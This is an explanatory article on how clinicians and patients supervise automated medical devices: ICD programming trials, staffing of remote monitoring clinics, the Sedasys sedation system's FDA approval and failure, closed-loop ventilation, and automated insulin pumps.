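For years, cardiologists programmed ICDs to treat quickly at fairly low heart rates because they feared that any delay could be fatal. Moss and colleagues tested this approach in the Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy (MADIT-RIT, 2012). According to the American College of Cardiology's *Review of Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality with ICD Programming (MADIT-RIT)* (2014), they randomly assigned 1,500 primary-prevention patients with new ICDs to one of three ways of programming the device. They excluded people with permanent atrial fibrillation, an earlier device, or a heart attack or coronary procedure in the previous three months.

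| Programming | 170–199 beats a minute | 200–249 | 250 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Treat after 2.5 seconds | Treat after 1 second | Treat after 1 second |
| High-rate | Record only | Treat after 2.5 seconds | Treat after 2.5 seconds |
| Delayed | Treat after 60 seconds | Treat after 12 seconds | Treat after 2.5 seconds |

These delays start once the device has detected an episode. The device would therefore treat a tachycardia of 180 beats a minute in about five seconds under conventional programming, in about a minute under delayed programming, and not at all under high-rate programming. In all three arms the devices tried pacing before a shock.

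The main outcome was the first treatment, either pacing or a shock, that an independent panel judged inappropriate. The hazard ratios below compare each new program with the conventional one, so 0.21 means first inappropriate treatments occurred at about a fifth of the conventional rate. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First inappropriate treatment, hazard ratio | 1 | 0.21 (0.13–0.34) | 0.24 (0.15–0.40) |
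| Inappropriate pacing, count | 104 | 20 | 25 |
| Inappropriate shocks, count | 31 | 14 | 15 |
| Appropriate pacing, count | 111 | 38 | 20 |
| Death from any cause, hazard ratio | 1 | 0.45 (0.24–0.85) | 0.56 (0.30–1.02) |
| First faint, hazard ratio | 1 | 1.32 (0.71–2.47) | 1.09 (0.58–2.05) |

Both new programs prevented most of the inappropriate treatment. Patients with high-rate programming also died at less than half the rate of those with conventional programming. The reduction in deaths with delayed programming narrowly missed statistical significance. The American College of Cardiology calls MADIT-RIT the first trial in which programming alone reduced deaths.

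The result on inappropriate treatment is solid, but the size of the effect on deaths is much less certain. Death was a secondary outcome, and the confidence interval for high-rate programming ran from a 15% reduction to a 76% reduction. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) described the results as "hypothesis generating". A later meta-analysis, *Impact of programming strategies aimed at reducing nonessential implantable cardioverter defibrillator therapies*, found 26% lower mortality across four randomised trials, which is probably closer to the true effect. It found no significant difference in fainting, whereas MADIT-RIT alone could not rule out a doubling. Boston Scientific funded MADIT-RIT, which used the company's devices.

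It is also unclear why fewer patients died with the new programs in MADIT-RIT. Shocks can injure heart muscle, and *Optimal Timing of Cardioverter-Defibrillator Implantation in Patients with Left Ventricular Dysfunction* cites an analysis of an earlier trial in which patients who received inappropriate shocks had twice the risk of death. But sicker hearts may account for both the shocks and the deaths. The new programs reduced pacing much more than shocks, so the American College of Cardiology suspects that needless pacing does more harm than doctors had thought. The trial was not designed to separate the effect of less pacing from that of fewer shocks.

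### Why the settings mattered so much

*AHA*, Stuart's news report on the trial, quotes an accompanying editorial in which the cardiologist Bruce Wilkoff urged physicians to adopt the principle of "waiting for certainty of detection before implementing therapy", and accepted that devices would then miss some important arrhythmias. A physician who follows this advice supervises the device by choosing its settings months or years before the event. Those settings apply to every episode until someone changes them, including episodes nobody could have watched.

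The panel judged pacing appropriate when the device had correctly identified a ventricular arrhythmia. A supervisor reviewing the conventional group's recordings one episode at a time would have approved of most of the pacing and left the settings alone. Yet the other two groups received far less of this pacing without a significant increase in appropriate shocks or fainting. Many of the tachycardias must have been stopping on their own, which only became obvious when the researchers compared groups with different settings.

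There is good evidence that remote monitoring helps, and MADIT-RIT does not contradict it, because the trial did not compare programming with monitoring. *2023 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS expert consensus statement on practical management* (Ferrick, Raj and colleagues, 2023), an international statement on running remote monitoring clinics, cites a trial called ECOST, in which remotely monitored patients had 74% fewer inappropriate shocks from fast rhythms arising above the ventricles than patients on standard follow-up. Monitoring helps by revealing atrial fibrillation or a faulty lead early enough for the clinic to change the treatment or the settings before the next episode, but it cannot stop a shock that the device is about to deliver.

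Settings also need supervision because an old or careless one stays in effect. *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming* notes that patients whose ICDs date from before the programming trials far outnumber each year's new recipients. The factory settings were no safeguard either. In 2016 Zanker and colleagues recommended the MADIT-RIT settings for primary prevention, but the factory two-zone configuration they listed began at 160 beats a minute, a lower rate than even the trial's conventional arm used. They advised individual programming for patients who had already survived a dangerous arrhythmia, a group the trial did not study.

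### Staffing a remote monitoring clinic

A bedside transmitter or a phone app collects data from the ICD and sends them to the manufacturer's server, where clinic staff read them. Even a system with "continuous connectivity" often transmits only once a day. Transmissions may be scheduled or triggered by an alert or the patient.

Ferrick and colleagues report that some institutions receive more than 100,000 transmissions a year from ICDs, pacemakers and other heart implants. Most alerts need no action, often because they repeat something the clinic already knows, such as a patient's chronic atrial fibrillation. In one study they cite, about two-thirds of transmissions showed something abnormal, but the rate of critical events was 4.1%. Staff who open so many reports that need no action are much like Bainbridge's control-room operators, who watch for a rare event among readings that look acceptable.

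The statement recommends at least three full-time staff, clinical and administrative together, for every 1,000 remotely monitored patients. Ferrick and colleagues started from the measured time staff spent reviewing transmissions and seeing patients in person, which came to 53.5 hours a week per 1,000 patients in Europe and 64.2 in the United States. At 40 hours a week, the American figure is about 1.6 full-time posts. It rises to 2.3 if 30% of the patients have implantable loop recorders, small devices that record the heart rhythm but do not treat it. They then used their judgement to round up to 3.0, allowing for other tasks, leave and possible weekend work. They rate the supporting evidence as limited.

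In an international survey, *Current practices in managing patients with cardiac implantable electronic devices*, clinics that knew of the statement looked after an average of 1,742 pacemaker patients and 875 ICD patients. Such a clinic would need about eight full-time staff to monitor all of them remotely.

Loop recorders, which deliver no treatment, take far more clinic time per patient to monitor than therapeutic devices such as ICDs. *Utilization and implementation of remote monitoring of cardiac implantable electronic devices*, on clinics in Australia and New Zealand, cites estimates of 6.7 to 8.4 hours a year for each patient with a loop recorder and 0.6 to 1.2 hours for each patient with a therapeutic device. A clinic could therefore fall behind on its ICD alerts because of the time it spends on loop recorders.

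The most direct remedy is to send fewer alerts. Varma (2023) reports in *Highlights from the 2023 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS expert consensus statement on practical management* that a core set of alerts covering shocks, battery and lead problems produced about one alert per patient per year. For 1,000 patients, that is about four each working day. Maines, Tomasi and colleagues (2024) describe in *Remote Monitoring* how they stopped scheduled transmissions from loop recorders at an Italian hospital and kept only the alerts.

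Turning off alerts also carries a risk, because the clinic decides in advance what it will not see. In *Sane Approach to Optimizing the Workload in Remote Monitoring* (2025), Sane, Jäntti and colleagues at Helsinki University Hospital turned off every alert they considered clinically irrelevant. As a safety check, they examined the last alerts and any changes to alert settings in patients who had died. Any clinic that turns off alerts should run a similar check.

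### An alert that nobody has read

Ferrick and colleagues divide important alerts into red and yellow. Red alerts are critical and include faults that could leave the patient without treatment. Yellow alerts are less urgent but still need review. A single shock is yellow, but more than two should trigger a red alert, since the device cannot report whether its shocks worked. They consider it reasonable for clinics to review and respond to high-priority alerts within one business day, starting with the red ones.

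If a patient receives three shocks on a Friday evening, a clinic that first reads the alert on Monday has met the standard of one working day, which rests on expert opinion. Most clinics work office hours, and Ferrick and colleagues found no research on whether responding outside them would help. They therefore want clinics to tell patients that monitoring is not an emergency service, and patients to have a separate emergency plan.

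The clinic is responsible for reading the alert. Manufacturers must keep their servers running and report interruptions, but the statement says their representatives should not triage data for the clinic. When a patient's transmitter loses its connection, the clinic and the patient are both responsible for restoring it. Lack of connection is common, since up to half of patients never activate their transmitters.

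If an alert goes unread and the patient is harmed, who is at fault depends on the wider law on supervising clinicians. Ferrick and colleagues mention clinics' worries about liability for a late response but offer no rule. Mansour's *Letter from the Editor in Chief* (2019), published in a heart-rhythm journal, said that large backlogs of unchecked device reports were "not unheard of".

An unread alert is most dangerous when the patient feels nothing. A patient who has had three shocks knows to call an ambulance, but one with a failing lead, which might prevent the next shock, may feel well. Some ICDs beep or vibrate to warn the patient, while others may alert only the clinic.

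## Computer-controlled sedation and ventilation

An implantable defibrillator treats the patient before any clinician could arrive, but sedation machines and ventilators work with staff in the room or nearby and depend on them for safety. A sedated patient who stops breathing can suffer brain damage within minutes unless somebody opens the airway or pushes air into the lungs with a bag and mask. Whoever supervises the machine therefore needs much of the skill that the machine replaces. The FDA kept a sedation system called Sedasys off the market for years largely because of this problem.

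### The parts of a closed loop

The FDA's guidance for manufacturers, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), describes a closed-loop device as consisting of a sensor, a control algorithm and an actuator. The algorithm calculates each correction from the sensor's reading, and the actuator, such as an infusion pump or a ventilator's gas blender, delivers it.

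Often the sensor cannot measure the variable the device is meant to control. A ventilator should control the oxygen in arterial blood, but continuous blood sampling is rarely practical, so the ventilator relies on a pulse oximeter, a clip that estimates oxygen saturation by shining light through a finger. Oximeters can be less accurate at low saturation. A nurse who doubts a reading can look at the patient before acting, whereas a controller may act on the reading without any such check. The FDA therefore warns that a sensor accurate enough for a bedside monitor may not be accurate enough for a closed loop.

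The body takes time to respond to a drug. An algorithm that keeps raising the dose until it detects an effect will give too much, because some of the drug has yet to act. The FDA suggests limiting the dose, how fast it can change, and the total delivered over time, including any drug that has not yet taken effect.

The FDA refers manufacturers to IEC 60601-1-10, the international standard for closed-loop controllers, for how to handle faults. The standard defines a fallback mode as the state a device enters when it detects a fault and stops operating. Stopping a short-acting sedative lets the patient wake up, but a patient who cannot breathe unaided could suffocate if the ventilator stops.

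When the fallback relies on a person, the FDA wants the manufacturer to allow for their reaction time and to verify that users can do what the situation requires. The screen should show why the mode changed, how much drug the patient has received and how the vital signs have changed. Before the nurse returns control to the device, it should prompt the nurse to enter any treatment given in the meantime, since otherwise the algorithm could exceed its own dose limits.

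The guidance also covers Bainbridge's worry that a controller can hide a patient's decline. A device should warn the user if it has run at its maximum rate for longer than expected without reaching the target. That warning could come very late, so the FDA also wants the display to show current and past doses.

These are recommendations, and a manufacturer may use another approach that satisfies the law. But under one quite strict recommendation, a manufacturer that instructs the user to recognise an emerging danger and intervene should provide test results showing that this is an adequate safeguard. The makers of Sedasys had faced much the same demand more than a decade earlier.

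### How Sedasys controlled propofol

Propofol is an anaesthetic that works and wears off quickly, but a little too much can stop a patient's breathing. Its US label restricts its use to people trained in general anaesthesia. For a colonoscopy, the gastroenterologist therefore usually had a nurse give midazolam, a slower sedative, with an opioid. Otherwise, the gastroenterologist brought in an anaesthesiologist or nurse anaesthetist to give propofol. Ethicon Endo-Surgery, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, developed Sedasys so that the gastroenterologist's own team could give propofol.

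According to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013), the team first entered a dose rate of up to 75 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute. The machine calculated a loading dose, gave it over three minutes and then continued at the chosen rate. It monitored oxygen saturation, breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and exhaled carbon dioxide. It also tested the patient's responsiveness by sounding a prompt and vibrating a handset that the patient had to squeeze. The patient's responses limited how far the team could raise the rate, and the team had to wait three minutes between increases.

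| What the sensors detected | What Sedasys did | What was left to the team |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen saturation below 96% | Raised the oxygen flow from 2 to 8 litres a minute | Nothing yet |
| Saturation down to 92%, or slowing breathing (yellow alarm) | Suspended propofol, then restarted it at a lower rate once the alarm cleared | Assess the patient |
| Saturation of 88% or less | Raised the oxygen flow to 12 litres a minute | Continue to assess |
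| Dangerously low oxygen, or a pause in breathing (red alarm) | Stopped propofol | Treat the patient, then restart the drug by hand |
| Abnormal blood pressure or heart rate (red alarm) | Sounded the alarm but left the dose alone | Find the cause and decide whether to stop |

The last row covers a fall in blood pressure, which the designers left to the physician to interpret because the algorithm could not determine the cause. If the fall was a nervous reflex, cutting the dose could be the wrong response.

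Sedasys could reduce or stop propofol by itself, but only a person could raise the dose. The clinician was therefore an operator when she wanted deeper sedation and a supervisor when the patient was getting too much, so no single level of automation describes both roles.

The clinician could also override the machine by pressing a separate button that gave an extra dose for passing discomfort. The button was blocked only for 90 seconds after each extra dose. It worked even during a red alarm for low oxygen, although the machine displayed a warning first. In the main trial, staff used the button in 77% of the colonoscopies the FDA analysed, and the extra doses made up 27% of the propofol given.

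### What the pivotal trial measured

Ethicon's main trial ran at eight US sites in 2007. The investigators randomly assigned 1,000 adults having a colonoscopy or an upper endoscopy (an examination of the gullet and stomach) to Sedasys or to the usual midazolam and opioid. In both groups, nurses with no training in general anaesthesia gave the sedation. The trial excluded patients with sleep apnoea or a body mass index of 35 or more.

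The main outcome was a score that combined how often oxygen saturation fell below 90% for more than 15 seconds, how far it fell and how long it stayed low.

| Outcome | Colonoscopy, Sedasys | Colonoscopy, usual care | Upper endoscopy, Sedasys | Upper endoscopy, usual care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 358 | 363 | 138 | 141 |
| Mean low-oxygen score | 17.8 | 98.8 | 38.6 | 60.2 |
| Patients with low oxygen | 18 (5%) | 56 (15%) | 17 (12%) | 24 (17%) |
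| Patients who stopped breathing for over 30 seconds | 127 (35%) | 119 (33%) | 52 (38%) | 57 (40%) |
| Mean recovery time, minutes | 2.7 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 7.0 |

The difference in the low-oxygen score was statistically significant for colonoscopy but not for upper endoscopy. Two sites had much higher scores than the rest in both groups, but the colonoscopy result remained significant when they were excluded. No Sedasys patient had a serious adverse event.

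More than a third of the patients stopped breathing for over half a minute, with or without Sedasys. The machine apparently did little to prevent these pauses, yet fewer of its colonoscopy patients ran short of oxygen, most likely because it automatically increased oxygen flow when saturation dropped. The protocol required at least 2 litres a minute for the usual-care group, but no machine increased their flow.

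The groups also received different drugs. Propofol wears off faster than midazolam, which probably accounts for much of the quicker recovery. To isolate the effect of the automation, the trial would have needed a group in which a clinician gave propofol by hand.

Twelve Sedasys patients (2.4%) became more deeply sedated than intended at some point, compared with five (1.0%) in the usual-care group. Some did not react to a painful squeeze of the shoulder muscle. With so few cases the difference could be due to chance, but deep sedation was a concern because a nurse without anaesthetic training might be unable to handle it.

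### From refusal to approval

In May 2009 an FDA advisory panel voted 8 to 2 that Sedasys was approvable with conditions. The panel unanimously wanted one member of the team to do nothing except watch the device and manage the patient's airway. But the FDA rejected the application in 2010, after anaesthesiologists' groups questioned the device's safety, according to Citeline's *Ethicon Gains PMA For SEDASYS; Opens New Opportunity In GI Medicine*, a trade report.

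The FDA had three objections, all concerning the professionals who would give propofol. First, given the episodes of deep sedation, it saw no justification for letting a wider group give the drug. Second, Ethicon had proposed training this group to manage such episodes, but had neither run nor planned a study of whether the training improved outcomes. Third, the FDA did not think that an added course in airway management would enable these professionals to give propofol safely.

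Ethicon challenged the decision through an appeal process that The Gray Sheet's *J&J’s Computer-Assisted Sedation System Gets FDA Panel Nod* describes as rarely used. The FDA approved Sedasys on 3 May 2013, based on the same trial but with much stricter conditions on its use. Teams could use it only for minimal to moderate sedation during colonoscopy or upper endoscopy, in adults who were healthy or had only mild illness.

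The person giving the sedation was not allowed to take part in the procedure and needed training in the pharmacology of propofol, recognising high-risk patients and signs of deepening sedation, reading exhaled carbon dioxide, and managing a blocked airway or weak breathing. An independent anaesthetic society had developed a suitable course, with online teaching and five simulated emergencies. An anaesthesia professional also had to be on site and immediately available, and the FDA expected Ethicon to write this into its contract with every hospital or clinic.

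Johnson & Johnson's announcement, *FDA Grants Premarket Approval (PMA) For The SEDASYS® System For Healthy Patients* (2013), was less cautious and advertised lower risks from oversedation. The trial supports that claim for low oxygen in colonoscopy patients, but more patients became too deeply sedated with Sedasys than with usual care.

The FDA was willing to drop the on-site requirement if two further studies met their targets. The first, with 866 patients, would record how trained users responded to alarms. They had to assess the patient at every yellow alarm and treat the patient appropriately at every red one, and a single confirmed failure to respond would keep the requirement in place. The second would follow 7,430 patients to show that no more than one in 1,000 needed rescue by an anaesthesia professional. It would fail if two patients needed rescue, or if even one did because of poor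 training.

These studies would have tested the supervisors at least as much as the device. An FDA list of required studies now shows both studies as terminated.

### Why Sedasys disappeared

Johnson & Johnson stopped selling Sedasys in 2016 after poor sales. Several explanations compete, and the conditions of approval bear on most of them.

Cost is probably the best explanation for Sedasys's poor sales. The device could pay for itself if it spared a clinic the expense of an anaesthesiologist or nurse anaesthetist, but the FDA required one on site. A large hospital would already have had one in the building, while an independent endoscopy clinic might have had to pay someone to stand by, and that person could just as well have given the propofol.

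The limits on which patients the machine could sedate, and how deeply, also shrank its market. Citeline estimated the potential at 15 million procedures in the United States, but sicker patients did not qualify, and clinics that treated them would still have needed another way to sedate them. The machine also could not serve gastroenterologists who preferred deep sedation.

Anaesthetists had money at stake, and their groups had objected before the FDA's 2010 refusal. Some people see the device's failure mainly as the result of a profession defending its income. However, the FDA's concerns about rescue had a basis in the trial data, and the effect of the opposition on hospitals' later purchasing decisions is hard to separate from the effect of cost.

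Poor sales are therefore weak evidence that automated sedation doesn't work. They also left unanswered the central question of whether a briefly trained team could manage without an anaesthetist nearby, because nobody completed the studies.

### A ventilator that chooses its own settings

Intensive care units already have staff who can rescue a patient who stops breathing, which removes the main obstacle that Sedasys faced. INTELLiVENT-ASV, a mode on ventilators made by the Swiss company Hamilton Medical, automates much more than Sedasys did.

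The fully closed-loop ventilation mode controls the size of each breath, the number of breaths a minute, the oxygen concentration, and the pressure left in the lungs at the end of a breath, which helps keep them open. *Use of a fully closed-loop ventilation mode in long-term ventilated ICU patients* (Arnal, Garnero and colleagues, 2012) describes its two main loops. One sets the total volume of air per minute, based on exhaled carbon dioxide or, if the patient is breathing actively, on the breathing rate. A formula then divides that volume into breaths of the size and frequency that require the least work. The other loop uses oxygen saturation to set the oxygen concentration and the end-of-breath pressure.

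The mode can also wean patients, gradually reducing its support as they start to breathe for themselves. It can run a trial of about half an hour with minimal support, and if the patient struggles, it ends the trial and restores the previous settings.

In the trial protocol *Effect of Automated Closed-loop ventilation versus convenTional VEntilation on duration and quality*, staff first enter the patient's sex and measured height, and choose a condition such as brain injury if one applies. They then select alarm limits and target ranges for oxygen and carbon dioxide. After the first arterial blood test, they adjust the targets, because exhaled carbon dioxide may differ from the level in the blood. In a second protocol, *POStoperative INTELLiVENT-adaptive support VEntilation in cardiac surgery patients (POSITiVE) II*, staff shift the target if the gap is 5 mm Hg or more. The ventilator's sensors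 would not reveal that gap, so the loop could hold carbon dioxide steady at the wrong level until someone took blood.

### Fewer adjustments, similar outcomes

Small trials suggest that the mode greatly reduces manual work. In *Comparison of an entirely automated ventilation mode, Intellivent-ASV, with conventional ventilation*, a randomised trial of 24 patients with severe lung injury, staff made a median of 2 manual adjustments over 48 hours with the mode and 17 without it. The settings changed more often with the mode when automatic changes were included. Breaths were also slightly larger, at 7.9 millilitres per kilogram instead of 7.2, which is near the top of the usual protective range of 6 to 8.

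A French trial, listed in *Closed-loop oxygen control for critically ill patients* as having 60 patients, had a similar result. Hamilton Medical's *Hyperoxemia in the ICU* reports that staff manually changed the oxygen settings a median of 0 times a day with the mode and 3 times without it. One investigator in *Feasibility study on full closed-loop control ventilation (IntelliVent-ASV™) in ICU patients* later took a part-time job with Hamilton Medical, the manufacturer, and another was its head of research.

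Fewer adjustments do not necessarily mean fewer interruptions. In *Comparative analysis of fully automated vs conventional ventilation*, a study of 220 heart surgery patients, critical alarms were about as frequent with automated ventilation as with conventional ventilation during the first three hours.

The largest test of patient outcomes is the ACTiVE trial, which Sinnige and colleagues reported in *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026). They enrolled adults within an hour of starting ventilation at seven intensive care units in the Netherlands and Switzerland, and analysed 1,201 of them. The main outcome was days alive and off the ventilator, out of 28. The median was 16.7 days with INTELLiVENT-ASV and 16.3 with conventional ventilation. The odds ratio was 0.91 (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 1.06), so the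 trial found no clear difference.

The Bottom Line's *ACTiVE*, an appraisal on a critical care review site, reports that deaths within 28 days were also almost equal, at 37.2% and 36.5%. Severe low oxygen was less common with the automated mode (16.0% against 21.1%), and so were rescue measures such as turning the patient face down (14.4% against 20.3%). Neither difference remained statistically significant after the investigators corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. The automated group scored better on quality of ventilation, but only 13% of patients had enough data for that comparison.

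Conventional ventilation in ACTiVE was unusually good because staff followed a strict protocol and checked at least three times a day whether each patient could manage with less support. The Bottom Line suggests that the automated mode might do more for patients in units with fewer or less expert staff. That is plausible, but such units would also have fewer people able to take over from it. ACTiVE excluded patients with extreme obesity, certain lung and nerve diseases or unreliable oximeter readings, so it provides little evidence about them.

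A hospital might reasonably adopt the mode just to save staff time, since patients fared about as well with it. The Bottom Line lists the effect on workload as a question for further research. A count of adjustments is a crude measure of workload, because a nurse who changes a setting has usually assessed the patient first and may still need to do so when the ventilator makes the change.

### Taking over at the bedside

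With INTELLiVENT-ASV, staff still decide on sedation, on turning the patient and on when to remove the breathing tube, and they sometimes need to run the ventilator by hand. In ACTiVE, patients in the automated group spent a median of 96% of their ventilated hours in the assigned mode. The remaining hours may well have included some of the most difficult ones, when clinicians would most need skill in choosing settings themselves.

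To take over well, the clinician also needs to know what the device has been doing. The University of York's *Considering human-machine interaction*, produced by a project on the safety of autonomous systems, describes the hazards using an autonomous insulin pump in intensive care. Its examples illustrate what can go wrong but don't measure how often it does.

In one example, a pump predicts that it will soon be unable to control a patient's blood sugar. It must determine when to hand over, to whom, and what information that person needs. It sounds an alarm and shows the nurse its past doses and its forecast. This warning would give her more time than a fallback that begins only after control has failed, but it works only if the pump can detect its own limits.

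In another example, a patient with sepsis needs tighter control of blood sugar than usual, but the pump does not detect this. The clinician may trust the pump because it has managed other septic patients successfully. In York's version, she notices the error because of her training and the pump's explanation of its decisions. Experiments on supervision would have to test whether real clinicians would notice it.

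York's remaining examples come from ordinary work. In one, a nurse may start insulin on a doctor's spoken order before the prescription is written, so a pump that requires an electronic order needs a manual override. In another, the pump calculates with 70% confidence that the patient needs a different dosing scale, begins the change and displays a marker of its uncertainty. The nurse can still reverse the change, but she has to see the marker and know enough about insulin dosing to disagree.

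An insulin error usually leaves more time for rescue than a blocked airway does. For sedation, the FDA divided the rescue between a trained team member who watched the patient throughout and an anaesthesia professional who could arrive at once. The anaesthesia professional kept up her skills by giving anaesthetics to other patients. Intensive care staff have no such separate practice if most of their ventilators run in closed loop. The FDA recognises loss of skill as a hazard and suggests simulator sessions in which trainees experience automation failures and missed warnings. A unit could also follow Bainbridge's advice and have staff set some ventilators by hand on every shift, which ACTiVE suggests would do patients little harm if the staff followed a good protocol.

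## Insulin pumps that set their own dose

A ventilated patient in intensive care has a nurse nearby, but people with type 1 diabetes wear their insulin pumps at home, at school and in bed. The clinician who prescribed the pump may not look at its data for weeks. Their bodies no longer make insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they need a continuous supply. Too little can lead within hours to diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, and too much can leave them confused or unconscious. In automated insulin delivery, a closed loop of sensor, algorithm and pump does most of the dosing, and the patient, or a child's parent, supervises it as a nurse would in hospital.

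### From a glucose reading to a dose

A continuous glucose monitor takes a reading every few minutes through a thin sensor under the skin. The pump usually delivers insulin through an infusion set, which is tubing that ends in a soft cannula under the skin. An algorithm uses the readings to predict glucose levels. It reduces or suspends basal insulin, the slow background supply, when the predicted level is low, and gives more insulin when it is high. Tandem's Mobi pump predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead, according to Tandem Diabetes Care's *Tandem Mobi Now FDA Cleared*. A new pump from MiniMed (2026) can adjust delivery and give a correction dose every five minutes.

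Insulin under the skin acts slowly, so a pump that waits for a meal to raise the sensor readings doses too late. Most commercial systems therefore require the patient to enter the grams of carbohydrate before eating. Engineers call them hybrid closed loops because they automate the basal insulin and some corrections but rely on the patient to report meals.

The mealtime dose depends on settings that a clinician tunes for each patient. Suppose the clinician has set a ratio of one unit of insulin per 10 grams of carbohydrate and a sensitivity factor of 40, meaning that one unit lowers glucose by about 40 mg/dl. If a patient with a glucose of 200 mg/dl and a target of 120 is about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrate, the pump calculates 6 units for the meal and 2 to bring glucose down to the target, then subtracts any insulin still working from an earlier dose. If glucose runs high after every breakfast,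 the clinician can change the morning ratio to one unit per 8 grams, which raises the carbohydrate part of the dose for the same meal to 7.5 units.

The iLet Bionic Pancreas, made by the American company Beta Bionics, has no such ratios. The FDA (2023) cleared it in May 2023 for people aged six and over with type 1 diabetes. The device starts dosing as soon as someone enters the patient's body weight, then keeps adapting to the patient. At meals the patient reports only whether the amount of carbohydrate is usual, more than usual or less than usual for them at that kind of meal. The iLet immediately delivers about three-quarters of the insulin it estimates for the meal. Users can raise or lower the glucose target of 120 mg/dl by 10 mg/dl, but they cannot change a dose or give an extra one through the device.

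### The iLet trial

*Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (Russell, Beck and Damiano, 2022) compared the iLet with standard care at 16 US centres for 13 weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 326 people aged 6 to 79, two-thirds of them to the iLet. The others kept their usual insulin injections or pump, and all had a continuous glucose monitor.

The main outcome was HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over the previous two to three months. The usual goal is below 7%, and only about a fifth of Americans with type 1 diabetes reach it. An episode of low glucose counted as a severe low if it impaired the person's thinking and required someone else's help.

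| Outcome | iLet (219 people) | Standard care (107 people) |
|---|---|---|
| HbA1c at the start | 7.9% | 7.7% |
| HbA1c at 13 weeks | 7.3% | 7.7% |
| Time between 70 and 180 mg/dl during the trial | 65% | 54% |
| Median time below 54 mg/dl | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Severe lows | 10, in 10 people | 3, in 2 people |
| Severe lows per 100 person-years | 17.7 | 10.8 |
| Reported high-glucose events | 214 | 2 |
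| Unscheduled visits | 64 | 12 |

After adjustment, HbA1c was 0.5 percentage points lower with the iLet (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 0.6), and patients spent about 2.6 more hours a day in the target range, a solid result for a device that starts from the patient's body weight. The rate of severe lows was higher with the iLet, but there were only 13 episodes in all, so the difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.39). The sensor data are more reassuring, since time below 54 mg/dl was nearly the same in both groups.

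About 30% of the standard-care group already used a hybrid closed loop. When Russell and colleagues excluded everyone who had used one before the trial, the difference in HbA1c grew to 0.6 points. The iLet's advantage over another automated pump is therefore probably smaller than the main result, though the trial did not compare them directly. The iLet group also had more contact with trial staff, which may have slightly improved its results. Beta Bionics supplied the devices and some of the funding, and two of the authors were its employees and shareholders.

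Later evidence does not include longer follow-up. *Efficacy and Safety of iLet Bionic Pancreas*, a 2025 meta-analysis, covers four randomised studies, each lasting 13 weeks, with reductions in HbA1c of about 0.5 to 0.6 points. More than 40,000 people have used the device, according to Beta Bionics (2026).

### Pumps that need no meal announcement

Announcing meals is a weak point because people forget or guess wrong. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*, a systematic review from July 2026, calls detecting unannounced meals one of the hardest problems in the field. *Fully closed-loop systems* (Lal, Braune and colleagues, 2026) ranks the stages of automation by what the patient still has to do.

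| Stage | What the system does | What the patient still handles |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor and pump without automation | Displays glucose and delivers what the patient orders | Everything |
| Low-glucose suspension | Withholds insulin when it predicts a low | High glucose, meals, exercise, faults |
| Hybrid closed loop | Also gives more insulin when glucose is high | Announcing meals and exercise, faults |
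| No meal announcement | Also covers meals | Exercise, illness, faults |
| No announcements at all | Also copes with exercise, stress and illness | Faults |
| Fully closed loop | Runs for days without attention | Occasional faults |

The patient has to deal with equipment faults in every row. The iLet belongs in the third row because it chooses and delivers every dose but depends on the patient to tell it when a meal is coming.

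Patients and their relatives built a system that fits the fourth row of the table before manufacturers did. They wrote OpenAPS, an open-source algorithm that runs on a phone or small computer and controls a commercial pump. When glucose rises unexpectedly, it delivers insulin sooner by giving a series of very small doses and cutting the basal supply to compensate. It must also reduce insulin quickly when glucose stops rising, or the patient's glucose will fall too low.

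The longest trial of this approach so far, CLOSE-IT, has reported preliminary results. Adults announced their meals for 12 weeks, and then a random half stopped announcing them for another 12. Those who stopped spent 66% of the time in the target range, compared with 69% for those who continued. After adjustment, the difference was 2.2 percentage points, or about half an hour less in range each day for those who stopped, with a confidence interval from 6.2 points worse to 1.7 points better. This met the trial's criterion for being no worse. The trial excluded people on low-carbohydrate diets, and according to the Lal review, high-carbohydrate meals remain difficult for any algorithm. An earlier pilot, Pancreas4ALL, found little difference between exact, rough and absent meal announcements, but it included only 16 adolescents at a camp, with three days on each method.

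Researchers have also tested CamAPS HX, a fully closed-loop system, in people whose diabetes is hard to manage. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes*, a 2026 review, describes a trial in 26 adults with type 2 diabetes who were on dialysis. Their glucose was in the target range 52.8% of the time with the system and 37.7% with their usual insulin. *Lived experience of fully closed-loop insulin delivery in adolescents* draws on a trial in 24 teenagers with type 1 diabetes and high HbA1c. They did not have to count carbohydrate or announce meals. They could press "Boost" or "Ease Off" to make the algorithm more or less aggressive, but the investigators told them not to do so routinely.

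In January 2026, Lal and colleagues knew of no commercial system with regulatory clearance for use without meal announcements. MiniMed describes its own system for such use as investigational. In October, Beta Bionics (2026) said it would start a pivotal trial by the end of the year to test an algorithm that needs only the user's body weight.

### Device, patient and clinician

With the iLet or a hybrid pump, the patient is an operator at mealtimes, because the meal dose depends on what they enter. For the rest of the day they are a supervisor. They wear the sensor, change the infusion set every few days, respond to alarms and take over if the loop fails. For a six-year-old, a parent is both operator and supervisor, including at night. None of these people is a professional, and few can hand the work over to someone else, as a clinician can at the end of a shift.

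Automating some tasks can also make the remaining ones easier to forget. Exercise can lower glucose sharply, so OpenAPS users tell the system about it by setting a temporary target. Lal and colleagues observe that people who no longer announce meals find it harder to remember to set this target, because they exercise less often than they eat. They also suspect that the extra step may discourage some people from exercising.

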